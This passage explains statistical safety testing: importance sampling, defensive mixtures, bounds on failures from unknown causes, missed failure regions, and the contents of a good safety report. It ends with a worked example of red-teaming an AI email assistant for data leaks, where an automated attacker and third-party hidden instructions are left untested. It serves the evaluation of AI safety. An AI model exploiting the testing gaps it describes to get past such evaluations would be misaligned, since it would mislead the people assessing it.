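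They now send a quarter of the simulated deliveries to each region and leave the other half ordinary. A crash in the side corridor has a weight of 0.001/0.25 = 0.004, and one on the ramp has a weight of 0.0005/0.25 = 0.002. Ignoring the few ordinary deliveries that also reach these regions, the variance per delivery is

$$0.25 \times 0.1 \times 0.004^2 + 0.25 \times 0.2 \times 0.002^2 - 0.0002^2 = 5.6 \times 10^{-7}$$

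This is 14 times the square of the crash rate, so a relative standard error of 10% takes 1,400 deliveries, compared with about 500,000 for plain sampling. A typical test would have 35 crashes in the corridor and 70 on the ramp, giving

$$\frac{35 \times 0.004 + 70 \times 0.002}{1{,}400} = 0.0002$$

which is the full rate of two in 10,000. The testers leave out the crashes from the search itself, because the search didn't draw those deliveries from a known distribution.

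They can also reuse the 1,400 deliveries for other distributions. Hesterberg (1995) notes this advantage in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*. If the ramp becomes ten times as common, they multiply the weights of the ramp crashes by ten and get a new crash rate of 0.0011 without more runs. This works for any change they can describe in advance.

Hesterberg estimated how likely a power company was to run out of oil over three winter months, using a separate proposal for each kind of failure. The probability was about 0.3%, and a shortage could build up in any of the seven combinations of one or more months. In a simplified model, drawing half the samples from the original distribution and half from a single proposal was 12 times as efficient as plain sampling. Replacing that proposal with seven, one for each combination, raised this to 55 times.

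Kim and colleagues automate the search. They start with random versions of a problem, shift the proposal distribution towards names and numbers that led to errors, and repeat this ten times. In the best case, this matched the precision of plain sampling with 156 times fewer runs. It barely reduced the number of runs on a problem where the errors were spread widely. The results also leave out cases where a model made too few errors to study, where a search would have the most trouble. Uesato and colleagues rejected this kind of search because their humanoid fell so rarely.

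### Why some draws should stay ordinary

The ordinary half makes this proposal a *defensive mixture*, which limits the weights as described earlier. If $g$ is the distribution that the testers designed and $\lambda$ is the ordinary share, then

$$q(x) = \lambda\,p(x) + (1-\lambda)\,g(x), \qquad \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} \le \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

The limit holds because $q(x)$ is never less than $\lambda p(x)$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, even a useless $g$ would at most about double the number of deliveries that plain sampling needs. Hesterberg generally uses a $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.5, and recommends fixing the number of ordinary draws instead of leaving it to chance.

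Suppose there is also a region D, which the search missed, and crashes there add another 0.0001 to the true rate. The ordinary share then affects the test as follows:

| Ordinary share | Deliveries for a 10% error on B and C | Ordinary deliveries among them | Chance of a crash in D | Upper limit on the crash rate outside B and C, if none occurs there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 730 | 73 | 0.7% | 4% |
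| 50% | 1,400 | 700 | 7% | 0.43% |
| 90% | 7,300 | 6,600 | 48% | 0.05% |

When half the deliveries are ordinary, 93% of tests contain no crash in D. In those tests, the testers report a crash rate of about 0.0002, with a standard error of about 10%, although the true rate is 0.0003.

The mixture still gives the testers an upper limit on the crash rate from unknown causes. The 700 ordinary deliveries are a small plain test of everything outside B and C, so the rule of three applies. The testers can report a crash rate of about 0.02% from known causes and at most 0.43% from unknown ones. To lower the 0.43% limit to 0.01%, they would need 30,000 ordinary deliveries. Importance sampling reduces the number of deliveries needed to measure known kinds of failure, but not the number needed to rule out unknown ones.

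Researchers are still working on how to choose the mixture. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) gives a bound for proposals learned from data, with one term that grows when the defensive share is too small and another that grows when it is too large. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) trains several proposals that repel one another, so they spread over separate failure regions, and adds a defensive component.

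### When the search misses a region

A missed region can matter far more than D does. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai et al., 2021) analyses a system with one normally distributed disturbance that fails at both extremes. Suppose the disturbance has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the system fails above 4 or below −3. Testers who know only about the upper failures centre their proposal on 4. This proposal produces a value below −3 about once in a trillion draws, so their estimate settles near 0.003% with a small calculated error, as with the ramp, although the true rate is 0.14%.

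The usual warning sign is a low *effective sample size*, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It falls when a few runs carry most of the weight. Corso and colleagues recommend it for spotting a poor proposal, and Yang and colleagues monitor it while training theirs, because training can concentrate on a few failures that are easy to find. But it depends only on the runs testers have drawn, and Hesterberg observes that these may include none from the neglected part of a failure region.

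Arief and colleagues therefore estimate an upper bound on the failure rate instead of the rate. They assume that if some conditions cause a failure, more extreme ones do too. A set of conditions then counts as safe only if the policy has passed a test at least as extreme in every respect, and everything else counts as a failure. The bound may be far too high, but under this assumption it can't leave out a failure region. The assumption is plausible for a robot on increasingly slippery floors, but it's hard to see what "more extreme" would mean for prompts, since a longer or ruder prompt isn't necessarily more dangerous.

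### What to report

A report of a safety test should state:

- **The distribution or region.** For a failure rate, this means where the test conditions came from. For a search, it means what the searcher was allowed to do. Both need the exact version of the policy and its tools.
- **The sample size and upper bound.** "No failures in 3,000 runs" should come with the 0.1% limit. An importance sampling estimate should come with the number of ordinary runs and the limit they put on unknown failures.
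- **The search effort and its measured strength.** This includes the number of attempts, the computing power, and the share of planted failures that the search found.
- **The grader's error rates.** Readers also need to know what kinds of output the testers used to measure them.
- **The states left untested.** Testers can't list every one, but they usually know which users, tools and attacks they left out.

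For numerical conditions, such as wind speed and friction, Corso and colleagues describe a measure that can help with the last item. It is the radius of the largest ball of possible conditions that contains no test. This radius is difficult to calculate with many variables, and for text it requires a meaningful distance between prompts.

Suppose a company has tested an AI assistant that answers customers' emails and must never reveal one customer's data to another. A typical summary might be:

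> The assistant leaked no data in 2,000 test conversations, a failure rate of 0%. Our attack team found no way to make it leak data. It is safe to release.

The corrected version is longer:

> We drew 2,000 conversations at random from last month's English-language emails without attachments and ran version 3 of the assistant once on each. Our grader flagged no leaks. It caught 40 of 50 leaks that we had planted, so we take its sensitivity to be at least 68%. On emails like these, the assistant leaks data in at most 0.22% of conversations. An automated attacker posed as a customer in 500 conversations of up to ten messages and obtained no data. The same attacker had found 9 of 20 weaknesses that we planted in copies of the assistant. We did not test attachments, other languages, longer conversations, or emails containing hidden instructions from a third party.

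The 0.22% comes from dividing the rule-of-three limit, 0.15%, by the lowest plausible sensitivity, 68%. Both limits have 95% confidence, so the result has at least 90% confidence. The calculation assumes that real leaks are as easy to recognise as the planted ones.

The attacker found only 45% of the planted weaknesses, so its failure here is weak evidence that no weakness of this kind exists. If the company previously put the chance of one at 50%, it should now put it at 35%.

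The company might still release the assistant, but the corrected version shows which gaps it would be accepting and how to address them. The company can test attachments before release or block them until it has tested them, much as the filter for the file-editing agent blocked untried calls that could lead to harm.
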